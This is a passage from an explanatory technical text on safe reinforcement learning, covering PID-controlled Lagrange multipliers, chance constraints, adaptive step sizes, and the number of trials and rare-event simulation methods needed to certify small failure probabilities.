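Starting from p = 0.6 with a gain of 20, the courier's p dips slightly below 0.5 once and is within 0.003 of 0.5 after 50 steps.

These figures assume the crash probability is known exactly. If λ were updated from a single trip per round, one crash would add 19 to it through the proportional term, enough to push p from 0.5 to 0 in one step. With batches of 100 trips, sampling error still gives p a standard deviation of about 0.08, or 0.8 percentage points of crash probability. The proportional term therefore needs large batches or smoothing.

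### The PID Lagrangian method

Stooke and colleagues took the idea from *PID control*, which engineers use for tasks such as keeping a furnace at a set temperature. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. In each iteration, the program measures the average cost C of an episode, compares it with the limit d, and sets

I ← max(0, I + C − d)

λ ← max(0, K_P · (C − d) + K_I · I + K_D · max(0, C − C_prev))

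where C_prev is an earlier average cost. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the ordinary multiplier update with a step size of K_I.

The proportional term responds to the present violation and damps oscillation. The integral term is still necessary, because only a running sum can hold λ at 40 when the violation is zero. The derivative term raises λ while the cost is rising, even if the cost is still within the limit, and has no effect when the cost falls. On its own it wouldn't stop the courier's oscillation, because in continuous time it only makes p rise more slowly, so each cycle takes longer.

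Measured costs are noisy, so the program smooths the proportional and derivative terms with moving averages. It also calculates the derivative from costs 15 iterations apart.

Two kinds of rescaling keep the policy steps stable. The first divides the whole policy gradient by 1 + λ, so a high multiplier can't produce an enormous step. At λ = 40, for example, the reward has a weight of 1/41 and the penalty 40/41. Stooke and colleagues also applied this rescaling to the ordinary multiplier method they compared against, so it doesn't explain the differences in their results.

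The second rescaling multiplies the cost gradient by the ratio of the lengths of the reward and cost gradients. For the courier, these lengths are 4 and 0.1, so the ratio is 40 and the best multiplier becomes 1. If every reward doubles, the ratio doubles too, and the best multiplier is still 1. Stooke and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 in PointGoal1, one of the Safety Gym tasks. Training was nearly identical in all three cases with this rescaling, but differed greatly without it.

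This second rescaling is harder to use with rare failures, because a batch without any can leave the ratio undefined.

### Results on Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues tested the method on four Safety Gym tasks, in which robots incur a cost for touching hazards during episodes of 1,000 steps. In DoggoButton1, which uses a four-legged robot with 12 joints, the average cost oscillated at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 when the method used only an integral gain, K_I = 0.01. Adding a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillation at all four limits and kept the returns good.

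A larger K_I also reduces oscillation. In DoggoGoal2 experiments with a cost limit of 50, the ordinary method's oscillations became smaller and faster as K_I grew, and eventually disappeared, but its returns fell. With a proportional gain of 0.25 or 1, most oscillations fell to the noise level once K_I was above 0.0001, and returns stayed relatively high until K_I reached 0.1. A designer could therefore choose K_I from a thousandfold range.

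The learning curves for DoggoButton1 suggest why the agent earns less reward when the multiplier changes quickly. With K_I = 0.1, the penalty's share of the gradient, λ/(1 + λ), jumped between its extremes during the first 500 iterations, so the agent learned almost only about reward in some iterations and almost only about safety in others. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the share stayed fairly steady, so the agent could learn about reward in every iteration.

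The experimenters measured the total violation in each run by summing the amounts by which the cost exceeded the limit in each iteration. Averaged over four runs, the proportional term lowered this total in all four tasks when K_I was below 0.1. Above that value, the integral term dominated.

The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in DoggoButton1. In another test, the experimenters raised the cost limit from 10 to 35 partway through training on PointGoal1. The derivative term made the cost rise to the new limit more gradually, which would give a human supervisor more time to step in.

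The experiments support the claim that a proportional term reduces violations during training and makes the multiplier's step size less critical. But they limited the average cost, not the share of episodes with a failure, so they don't show how well the term works when the only signal is a rare yes-or-no failure. The experimenters also chose the gains by hand.

### A version for chance constraints

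*Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to a limit on failure probability. It treats two older methods as incomplete controllers. An ordinary multiplier is integral control. A quadratic penalty, ½ · K_P · (F − δ)² for policies over the limit, has the same gradient as a multiplier of K_P · (F − δ), so it is proportional control.

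Proportional control alone always leaves some violation when the limit restricts the policy, as does the quadratic term in the multiplier described earlier. With a gain below 800, even a violation of five percentage points gives a multiplier below 40, so the courier always takes the shortcut. But any gain above 200 makes unit policy steps unstable, so no gain works at that step size.

Combining the two terms solves this problem, but integral control has another weakness when the limit is very strict. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and an untrained policy fails half the time. One iteration adds 0.499 to the integral. Once the policy never fails, each iteration subtracts only 0.001, so undoing that one iteration takes 499 more. In the meantime, λ is far too high and the policy earns little reward. The quantile method described earlier had a similar problem, with λ rising faster than it fell.

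The remedy is *integral separation*, which limits what a large violation can add to the integral. In the car-following experiment, the rule was:

- If the violation exceeds 20 percentage points, the integral doesn't change.
- If it is between 5 and 20 points, the integral grows by 30% of the violation.
- If it is smaller, or the policy is within the limit, the integral changes by the full amount.

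The proportional term has to correct large violations by itself. If K_P were too small to do so, the violation could stay above 20 points and the integral would never grow.

The experimenters set the failure limit at either 10% or 0.1%. All methods used the model-based gradient, and each result is an average over five runs:

| Method | K_P | K_I | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak penalty | 12 | 0 | Missed both limits |
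| Strong penalty | 80 | 0 | Missed both limits and oscillated rapidly |
| Ordinary multiplier | 0 | 18 | Roughly met both limits, but oscillated at 10% |
| Both terms, with integral separation | 15 | 0.6 | Met both limits without periodic oscillation |

The combined method also earned more reward than the ordinary multiplier. The weak penalty earned even more, but it did so by failing too often. The experimenters had tuned the ordinary multiplier separately, giving it a K_I 30 times as large as the combined method's. With K_I = 0.6, the ordinary multiplier gave what they called "terrible results".

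One experiment tested integral separation by training five policies under the 0.1% limit, deliberately starting with policies that failed more than half the time. Without separation, the integral rose sharply, and the policies became completely safe but their rewards stayed low. With separation, the policies met the limit and earned higher rewards. This shows the benefit in a hard case, not in a typical run.

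In a preprint, Peng and colleagues tested 13 combinations of K_P, K_I and the 30% factor under the 10% limit. Average return ranged from 21.25 to 23.01 and average safety from 88.2% to 91.6%, which is little variation given that K_P ranged from 3.75 to 60. But six combinations fell slightly short of the required 90% safety. Safety varied most between runs at the highest K_P, with a spread of 6.6 percentage points, as one would expect from a gain that is too large.

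### What the convergence proof covers

In the journal version, Peng and colleagues prove that the method converges to a locally optimal policy that meets the limit, if training starts close enough to one. They define an energy that combines how fast the policy is changing with the square of the violation. Friction makes this energy fall until the policy stops changing and the violation is zero.

The friction comes from the curvature of the Lagrangian plus K_P · ∇F∇Fᵀ, a matrix built from the gradient of the failure probability. The proof requires this sum to be positive definite, meaning it slows movement in every direction. For the courier, the sum is 0.01 · K_P, so any positive gain is enough. For a neural network with many weights, K_P · ∇F∇Fᵀ slows only movement that changes the failure probability, so the curvature has to provide friction in all other directions. The paper incorrectly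 calls this matrix positive definite in that case too. The proof also assumes exact estimates and an inactive separation rule.

The real-robot experiment described earlier used this method with K_P = 60 and K_I = 0.02. The robot came closer to the obstacle than allowed only in the two scenarios with an aggressive obstacle. In the others, it drove round a slow obstacle but stopped to let a faster one pass. The experiment included no other multiplier rule for comparison, so the robot's success can't be credited to the damping.

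### Step sizes that depend on the multiplier

Training can also become unstable because the policy's step size is wrong for the current λ. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues, 2024) shows this on a simulated driving task by holding λ fixed. A step size of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 at λ = 1, but worse at λ = 5.

The Lagrangian contains λ times the cost, so a larger λ can make it curve more sharply, and a step of a given size then overshoots more easily. If the reward's curvature is at most L_R and the cost's is at most L_C, the curvature of the Lagrangian is at most L = L_R + λ · L_C. Chen and colleagues derive two bounds on the error of a policy step, one minimised by a step size of 1/(2L) and the other by μ/(2L²), where μ is the Lagrangian's smallest curvature in any direction. They assume in both derivations that the Lagrangian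 is strongly convex, but acknowledge that this is generally untrue in reinforcement learning.

L_R, L_C and μ are expensive to estimate, so the practical version replaces them with constants chosen by hand. The experiments used

0.001/(λ + 3) and 0.015/(λ + 6)²

As λ rises from 0 to 5, the first step size falls from 0.00033 to 0.00013 and the second from 0.00042 to 0.00012.

Stooke and colleagues divide the gradient by 1 + λ for a similar purpose. With plain gradient steps, this is the same as dividing the step size by 1 + λ. But Peng and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. This cancels most of the effect of rescaling the gradient, but not the effect of changing the step size.

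Chen and colleagues set the multiplier by PID control in every run, so their comparison isolates the effect of the policy's step size. They compared adaptive rules with four constant step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.001, on four simulated tasks with a cost limit of 10. The adaptive rules did better than every constant step size in two tasks and about as well as the best one in the other two. Training time was about the same for adaptive and constant step sizes.

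For one of the tasks, they also scaled each rule by eight factors between 0.2 and 4, to see how much a poor choice would matter:

| Step-size rule | Average return | Average cost | Settings with an average cost above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 514.2 ± 41.5 | 8.99 ± 4.15 | 3 of 8 |
| 0.001/(λ + 3), scaled | 529.1 ± 15.7 | 10.99 ± 4.03 | 4 of 8 |
| 0.015/(λ + 6)², scaled | 531.4 ± 14.9 | 9.94 ± 3.41 | 3 of 8 |

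The adaptive rules made the return higher and less dependent on the setting, but they didn't make the agent safer. Most of the difference in return arises because the agent learned too slowly with the smallest constant step size. Without the smallest setting of each rule, the difference shrinks from about 16 to about 6.

### A comparison in which PID control made little difference

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, found much less benefit from PID control. Even after considerable tuning, they saw no significant difference between agents trained with an ordinary multiplier and agents trained with the PID version, using K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01. They trained both for comparison with their own method, which adds the remaining safety budget to the state and penalises the agent at every step after the budget runs out, with the aim of keeping every episode within it.

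The table shows the costs of episodes during training. In the last two columns, 10% and 1% of episodes cost more than the figure given or about the same:

| Task and method | Average | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (budget 10), ordinary multiplier | 6.44 | 12.44 | 14.85 |
| Reacher, PID | 5.68 | 10.02 | 10.94 |
| Point Goal (budget 20), no constraint | 16.18 | 52.00 | 55.08 |
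| Point Goal, ordinary multiplier | 19.21 | 52.00 | 55.05 |
| Point Goal, PID | 18.24 | 52.00 | 59.78 |

Point Goal is a weak test of damping. The unconstrained agent's average cost was already below the budget, so the right multiplier was about zero and there was little oscillation to remove. The high quantiles arise because both methods limit only the average cost, not because of oscillation. PID control can bring the average to its limit more smoothly, but it can't stop one episode in ten from exceeding twice the budget.

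In Reacher, where a robot arm must avoid an unsafe region, the budget did restrict the agent. The PID version had fewer very costly episodes, and according to the paper's main text, PID control made training somewhat more stable. But none of the Lagrangian methods converged on this task. The negative result is therefore stronger evidence about final performance than about oscillation.

### Where matters stand

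A 2025 study by Spoor and colleagues compared fixed and automatically adjusted multipliers. Automatic updates oscillated during training. PID control reduced the oscillations, but it needed careful tuning to perform consistently better across tasks. The proportional term makes K_I easier to choose, but K_P must also be chosen, and no general rule yet gives the right values for a new task.

A designer can calculate the critical gain for the courier because its gradients are known. The gain depends on how strongly the policy responds to λ and how strongly failures respond to the policy, and both can change during training. The method of Lu and colleagues, described earlier, avoids oscillation without a PID controller, though so far only on a small problem.

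There is even less evidence for limits on failure probability. Peng and colleagues tested only one simulated driving task, with an exact model and 4,096 simulated trajectories per iteration. At a failure probability of 0.1%, about four trajectories fail per iteration, which is enough to estimate the violation roughly. A physical robot that made 100 trips per iteration would have no failures in nine iterations out of ten, and in most of the others the measured rate would be 1%, ten times the limit. The proportional and derivative terms would then respond mainly to sampling noise.

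## How many trials it takes to check a small failure probability

The designer still has to test a trained policy, because few of the theorems cover deep networks and an oscillating training run can stop while the failure probability is above the limit. The test consists of holding the policy fixed, running it for fresh episodes and counting the failures, which takes many episodes when the limit is small.

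### Counting episodes

If a policy fails with probability F, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − F)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when F is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After n episodes without a failure, the designer can therefore be 95% confident that F is at most 3/n. Showing that F is at most 1% with this confidence takes 299 episodes without a failure. If one episode fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and showing that F is at most 1% takes 473 episodes in total.

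Paternain and colleagues tested a policy for 99.9% safety in 500 runs, which is too few to establish that level. Even if no run failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability would be 0.6%, six times the limit. A policy that failed twice as often as allowed would have a 37% chance of completing all 500 runs without a failure.

Measuring F takes far more episodes than bounding it. As Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, point out, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is √((1 − F)/F) times its average, which grows without bound as F shrinks. Averaging over n episodes divides this ratio by √n. For a failure probability of 1%, a standard error of one tenth of F requires 9,900 episodes, of which about 99 fail. Rarer failures need about the same number of failed episodes, so the total grows as 1/F:

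| Failure probability | Failure-free episodes to show it is no higher (95% confidence) | The same at 99.9% confidence | Episodes to measure it to within a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 688 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 | 99,900 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 6.9 million | 100 million |

At one minute per episode, a single robot would need almost six years for 3 million episodes and 190 years for 100 million.

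A policy that meets the 1% limit can easily fail a test that requires 299 episodes without a failure. When the limit restricts the policy, primal-dual training pushes the failure probability up to the limit, and a policy that fails in exactly 1% of episodes passes the test only 5% of the time. A policy that fails in 0.5% of episodes passes 22% of the time. To give this second policy a 90% chance of passing, the test needs about 2,600 episodes and can allow up to 17 failures.

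### The failure rate allowed and the confidence in it

In the statement "at most 1% of episodes fail, with 95% confidence", 1% is the highest failure rate allowed for the policy, so a robot may crash on average once in a hundred trips after its release. The 95% confidence means that a policy with a higher failure rate has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that this particular policy is within the limit.

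Papers use conflicting symbols for the failure limit and the confidence in the test. Lu and Yi write δ for the failure limit and ζ for the chance that the test is wrong. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses ε for the failure limit and δ for the confidence.

Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra episodes than lowering the failure limit δ. The number of failure-free episodes needed is about ln(1/ζ)/δ, so cutting ζ from 5% to 0.1%, a factor of 50, multiplies the number of episodes by only 2.3, while cutting δ by the same factor multiplies it by 50.

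The stated confidence holds for one test of a policy chosen beforehand. Suppose a designer tests 14 saved policies, all with failure probabilities just over the limit, and releases the first that passes. Each has nearly a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. *SNPL* (2025) avoids this by testing the chosen policy on separate data, as in the high-confidence training of language models described earlier.

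### Making failures more common in simulation

*Rare-event simulation* methods estimate F with fewer episodes. One of them, importance sampling, draws episodes from an altered distribution q instead of the real one, p. It gives each failed episode a weight of p(τ)/q(τ) and each safe episode zero, then averages these values over all the episodes.

Suppose, for example, that a delivery robot hits someone only if its brakes fail and a person steps out in the same episode. The two events are independent and each has a probability of one in a thousand, so F is one in a million. The designer sets both probabilities to one half in the simulator. A quarter of the simulated episodes now end in a collision, and each collision gets a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 0.000004. The average weight over all episodes, counting those without a collision as zero, is still one in a million, but getting the standard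 error down to a tenth of F takes 300 episodes instead of 100 million.

This calculation relies on both one-in-a-thousand probabilities being correct. If the brakes really fail once in 500 episodes, the estimate is half the true value however many episodes the designer runs. If the designer changes only the policy's action probabilities, the environment's probabilities cancel in the weight, as they do in the policy gradient, so the method needs no model of the physics. But this mainly helps with failures that depend on the agent's own random choices, and on a real machine it would also cause real failures.

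The altered distribution must also cover every way to fail. Suppose that ice causes a collision in one episode in 100,000, and that the simulator includes ice at its ordinary frequency because the designer didn't think of it. The true failure probability is then 11 in a million, but 99.7% of 300-episode tests would contain no collisions caused by ice and would give an estimate close to one in a million. The estimator is still unbiased, because the few remaining tests can give estimates that are far too high, but a designer who runs only one test will almost certainly underestimate the risk. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) gives the same warning about failures that occur in several separate ways.

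Very large weights cause a related problem. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) restrict the altered distribution so that the estimate has finite variance, but they note that this doesn't guarantee a stable estimate from a fixed number of samples. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a *defensive mixture*, which draws some episodes from the ordinary distribution. If a tenth of the episodes are ordinary, no weight can exceed 10. But an unforeseen kind of failure still appears mainly in the ordinary episodes, and ruling one out at a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million of those, as many as it would without importance sampling.

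*Subset simulation* and *multilevel splitting* estimate a small failure probability in stages. The program estimates how often the robot comes within a metre of a person, then how often it comes within half a metre once it is within a metre, and so on down to contact. It then multiplies these probabilities. Six stages with a probability of one in ten each give one in a million. Under ideal conditions, about 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in total, give a standard error of a tenth of the failure probability. *Multi-Level Multi-Fidelity Methods for Path Integral and Safe Control* (2025) applied subset simulation to a system with five variables that must all stay above zero, using intermediate thresholds of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The paper's own method, which combines simulations with different levels of detail, was more accurate than subset simulation and plain sampling. Staged methods need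 a measure of how close the agent is to failing, so they don't help with failures that come without warning.

### Failures as rare as one in a billion

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to language models. The prompt is fixed, and the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens (words and word fragments). Plain sampling would need about 10¹¹ responses to measure a probability of one in a billion to within 10% of its value.

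The method trains a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. The event almost never occurs at first, so training increases a smooth substitute, such as the average log-probability of a given token. A penalty keeps the copy's token probabilities close to the original's, because otherwise the copy would concentrate on a few easy ways to produce the event. Both models give the probability of every token, so the program can calculate the importance weights exactly.

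They tested the method on 319 events and two small models. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token, because the true probability of such an event can be calculated accurately. For responses of 50 tokens and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method typically needed about 1,100 responses to get within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed 92 million. Including the training of the copy, the method took about 950 times less computation than plain sampling.

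For events that required three tokens in any order, the savings were much smaller, at most 11-fold after accounting for training. For events common enough to appear in a few hundred ordinary responses, training the copy used far more resources than it saved.

These tests are favourable because a designer rarely has such a good substitute for "the agent deleted important data". Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the weights in a sample can look stable while the copy misses whole groups of responses that contain the event. The estimate is then usually too low, and the error can't be detected from the sample.

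### Training against rare failures

Rare-event methods are harder to use in training than in testing, because the best altered distribution depends on the policy, which keeps changing. Lam and Meesena call this a "curse of circularity", and show that adapting the distribution to the current policy at every step isn't enough to overcome it.

They explain that for a penalty of λF to matter next to a reward of about 1, the multiplier λ must be on the order of 1/F, or about a million when the limit on F is one in a million. At that λ, a policy that fails in 1% of episodes has a penalty of 10,000. A gradient step small enough for that policy is far too small near the solution, and a larger step overshoots.

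A one-dimensional problem demonstrates this, where the goal is to find the level that a normally distributed variable exceeds only very rarely. Starting from 0, where exceeding the level is common, the search made slow progress with a step size of 0.00001. With 0.0001 it overshot the answer, reaching about 5.4, and then moved back slowly. With 0.001 or more it diverged. Starting from 10, on the safe side of the answer, it converged with a well-chosen step size and variance reduction. Without variance reduction, each step needed 10,000 times as many samples to be equally stable.

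Lam and Meesena therefore recommend a *safe start*, meaning a first solution whose failure probability is already low. They keep the weight on failure fixed, so their analysis doesn't apply directly to a multiplier that starts at zero and grows. But it is another reason to be wary of starting with a policy that ignores the limit.

Other recent work tries to learn more from the few bad episodes available. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replays samples with extreme costs more often during training. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) fit a formula to the costs above a high threshold and train the policy on the fitted tail. They tested this method on hedging against large market movements. Both methods extrapolate from bad outcomes to worse ones, so they need a cost that varies in size rather than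 a yes-or-no signal.

Prashant and Easwaran look for useful starting states instead. They estimate a strict and a lenient version of the region where the policy is safe. A generative model then produces states that lie between the two, and the agent continues training from those states.

### Checking many policies with the same samples

Testing policies one at a time is wasteful, because episodes from one policy don't directly show how safe another would be. Lu and Yi instead sample transitions from every combination of state and action, and use the same samples to bound the failure probability of any policy.

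Their method tracks how much of an episode's cost budget remains, counted in small units. In their power-grid experiment, described below, the budget is 0.30 and one unit is 0.0015. The method first sets aside 0.005 for costs after step 48, which discounting makes tiny, and rounds the rest down to 196 units. It rounds each discounted cost up to a whole unit. With γ = 0.85, a cost of 0.1 uses 67 units at step 0 and 14 at step 10. All the rounding is cautious, so any episode that exceeds the real budget also exceeds the rounded one.

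Let q(s, b, t) be the probability of overspending by the final step, starting from state s at step t with b units left. If the policy's action a uses w units, then

q(s, b, t) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b − w, t + 1)

At the final step, q is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. The program then works backwards to the start. For example, if an action is equally likely to lead to a state with a 2% probability of overspending or one with a 10% probability, the action's probability of overspending is 6%.

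The transition probabilities P are unknown, so the method estimates them from n samples per state and action, then uses the worst values still plausible given those samples. In the power-grid experiment with 1,500 samples, a measured 50–50 chance could be as uneven as 60–40. The pessimistic probability in the example is therefore 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%. With 5,000 samples, it falls to about 6.5%.

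The plausible ranges are set for the transitions and don't depend on the policy. In the experiment, there is at least a 95% probability that they all contain the true values, in which case the pessimistic bound holds for every policy at once. The program can therefore use the data to choose the policy with the highest estimated return among those that pass, without lowering the confidence. If none passes, it returns "UNRESOLVED".

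Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the total number of samples that guarantees a good policy is

|S| · |A| · [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ]

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and ε is the permitted loss in return. The margin ρ is how far below the limit a policy's failure probability must be for the method to be sure of finding something as good. The first term is the usual cost of learning to earn reward without any constraint. The second is the cost of checking safety, and it quadruples when the margin halves.

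Lu and Yi also prove a matching lower bound, which means that in the worst case no method that learns from such samples can succeed with substantially fewer. However, the proof of the safety part uses cases with failure probabilities of about 22%, where yes-or-no outcomes are very noisy. The bound therefore doesn't show that a limit of one in a million requires around 10¹² samples for every state and action.

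The method still isn't practical for such a limit. With the settings of the power-grid experiment, a transition that never occurred in 5,000 samples could have a probability of up to 0.7%, and the pessimistic calculation has to allow for that possibility.

### A method that may return no policy

Lu and Yi's second method learns from whole episodes and doesn't estimate transition probabilities. It uses policy gradients, but with a fixed quadratic penalty instead of a multiplier. Such a penalty leaves some violation of the constraint, so the method trains against a limit of δ − 2ρ to offset it.

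When training ends, the program picks one of the policies from the run at random and tests it on fresh episodes. It accepts the policy if the measured failure rate plus ρ/2 is at most δ, and otherwise returns "UNRESOLVED". For m constraints, the number of test episodes per constraint is

2 · ln(2m/ζ)/ρ²

With one constraint, a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence (ζ = 0.05), this is 2 × 3.689/0.0001, or about 74,000 episodes, which is enough to keep the sampling error within half a percentage point whatever the true failure probability is.

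That generality makes the formula require far more episodes than necessary when failures are rare, because a low failure rate has much less sampling noise than the formula allows for. If the limit is one in a million and a policy fails half as often, the formula requires about 30 trillion episodes, while a test based on the exact probabilities of each number of failures needs about 26 million to pass the policy nine times out of ten.

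In a small artificial problem with a 13% limit on failure probability, the method trained on 168 million episodes with a margin of 0.0035. The last policy failed in 12.8% of episodes, which is above the training limit of 12.3% but below the real limit of 13%. The randomly chosen policy failed in 12.62% of 602,267 fresh episodes. Adding half the margin gives 12.79%, so the program accepted this policy. Its return was 4.30, compared with 4.40 for the best deterministic policy within the limit and 4.51 for the best randomised policy found by a numerical search.

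The theorem about training shows only that training produces a policy close to satisfying the conditions for a local optimum. It assumes, among other things, that training starts with a policy already within the stricter limit. The safety guarantee comes from the fresh test, so it requires neither this result nor this assumption.

### The power-grid experiment

Lu and Yi tested the method that samples transitions on a simulated grid with 14 connection points and one battery. The controller charges or discharges the battery to earn revenue without overloading the power lines. The total overload may exceed its budget in at most 15% of episodes. There are 176 states, five actions and 145 candidate policies, and the experimenters ran 60 trials for each sample size:

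| Samples per state and action | Trials that returned a policy | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or fewer | 0 of 60 | – |
| 1,500 | 59 of 60 | 4.452 |
| 5,000 | 60 of 60 | 4.464 |

With 5,000 samples, or 4.4 million in total, every trial found the best permitted candidate. All 599 policies returned across the sample sizes met the limit under the true transition probabilities. A comparison method limited the expected cost strictly enough to guarantee the same 15% limit. It produced no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer, and reached an average return of 4.455 with a million. The chance constraint was therefore much easier to certify, although the difference in return is only about 0.2%.

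The experiment suits the method well because the simulator can start from any state and action, each action has at most four possible next states, and the costs are known. The program could also check all 145 candidates one by one. Lu and Yi show that finding the best deterministic policy under such a constraint is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their sample bounds assume that a planner has already solved this problem. The experiment's 15% limit is also far above the probabilities of the rare failures that are hardest to check.

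### What no count settles

All these counts apply only to the environment that produced the episodes. Prashant and Easwaran explicitly assume that the episodes sampled in training are representative of those after deployment. Suppose a warehouse robot completes 3 million simulated trips on dry floors without a crash. If 1% of real trips are on wet floors, where it crashes once in a thousand trips, its real failure probability is at least ten in a million. More simulated trips on dry floors would tighten the bound only for dry floors.

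The episodes must also be independent. A thousand runs on each of three warehouse maps give good evidence about those maps, but they cover only three samples of what a new map might be like. If the designer retrains the policy, the count restarts from zero.

A test counts only the failures that the failure signal records. If the robot's bumper detects collisions with shelves but not with a glass door, the test can count episodes in which the robot breaks the door as successes, even if it runs for millions of episodes.
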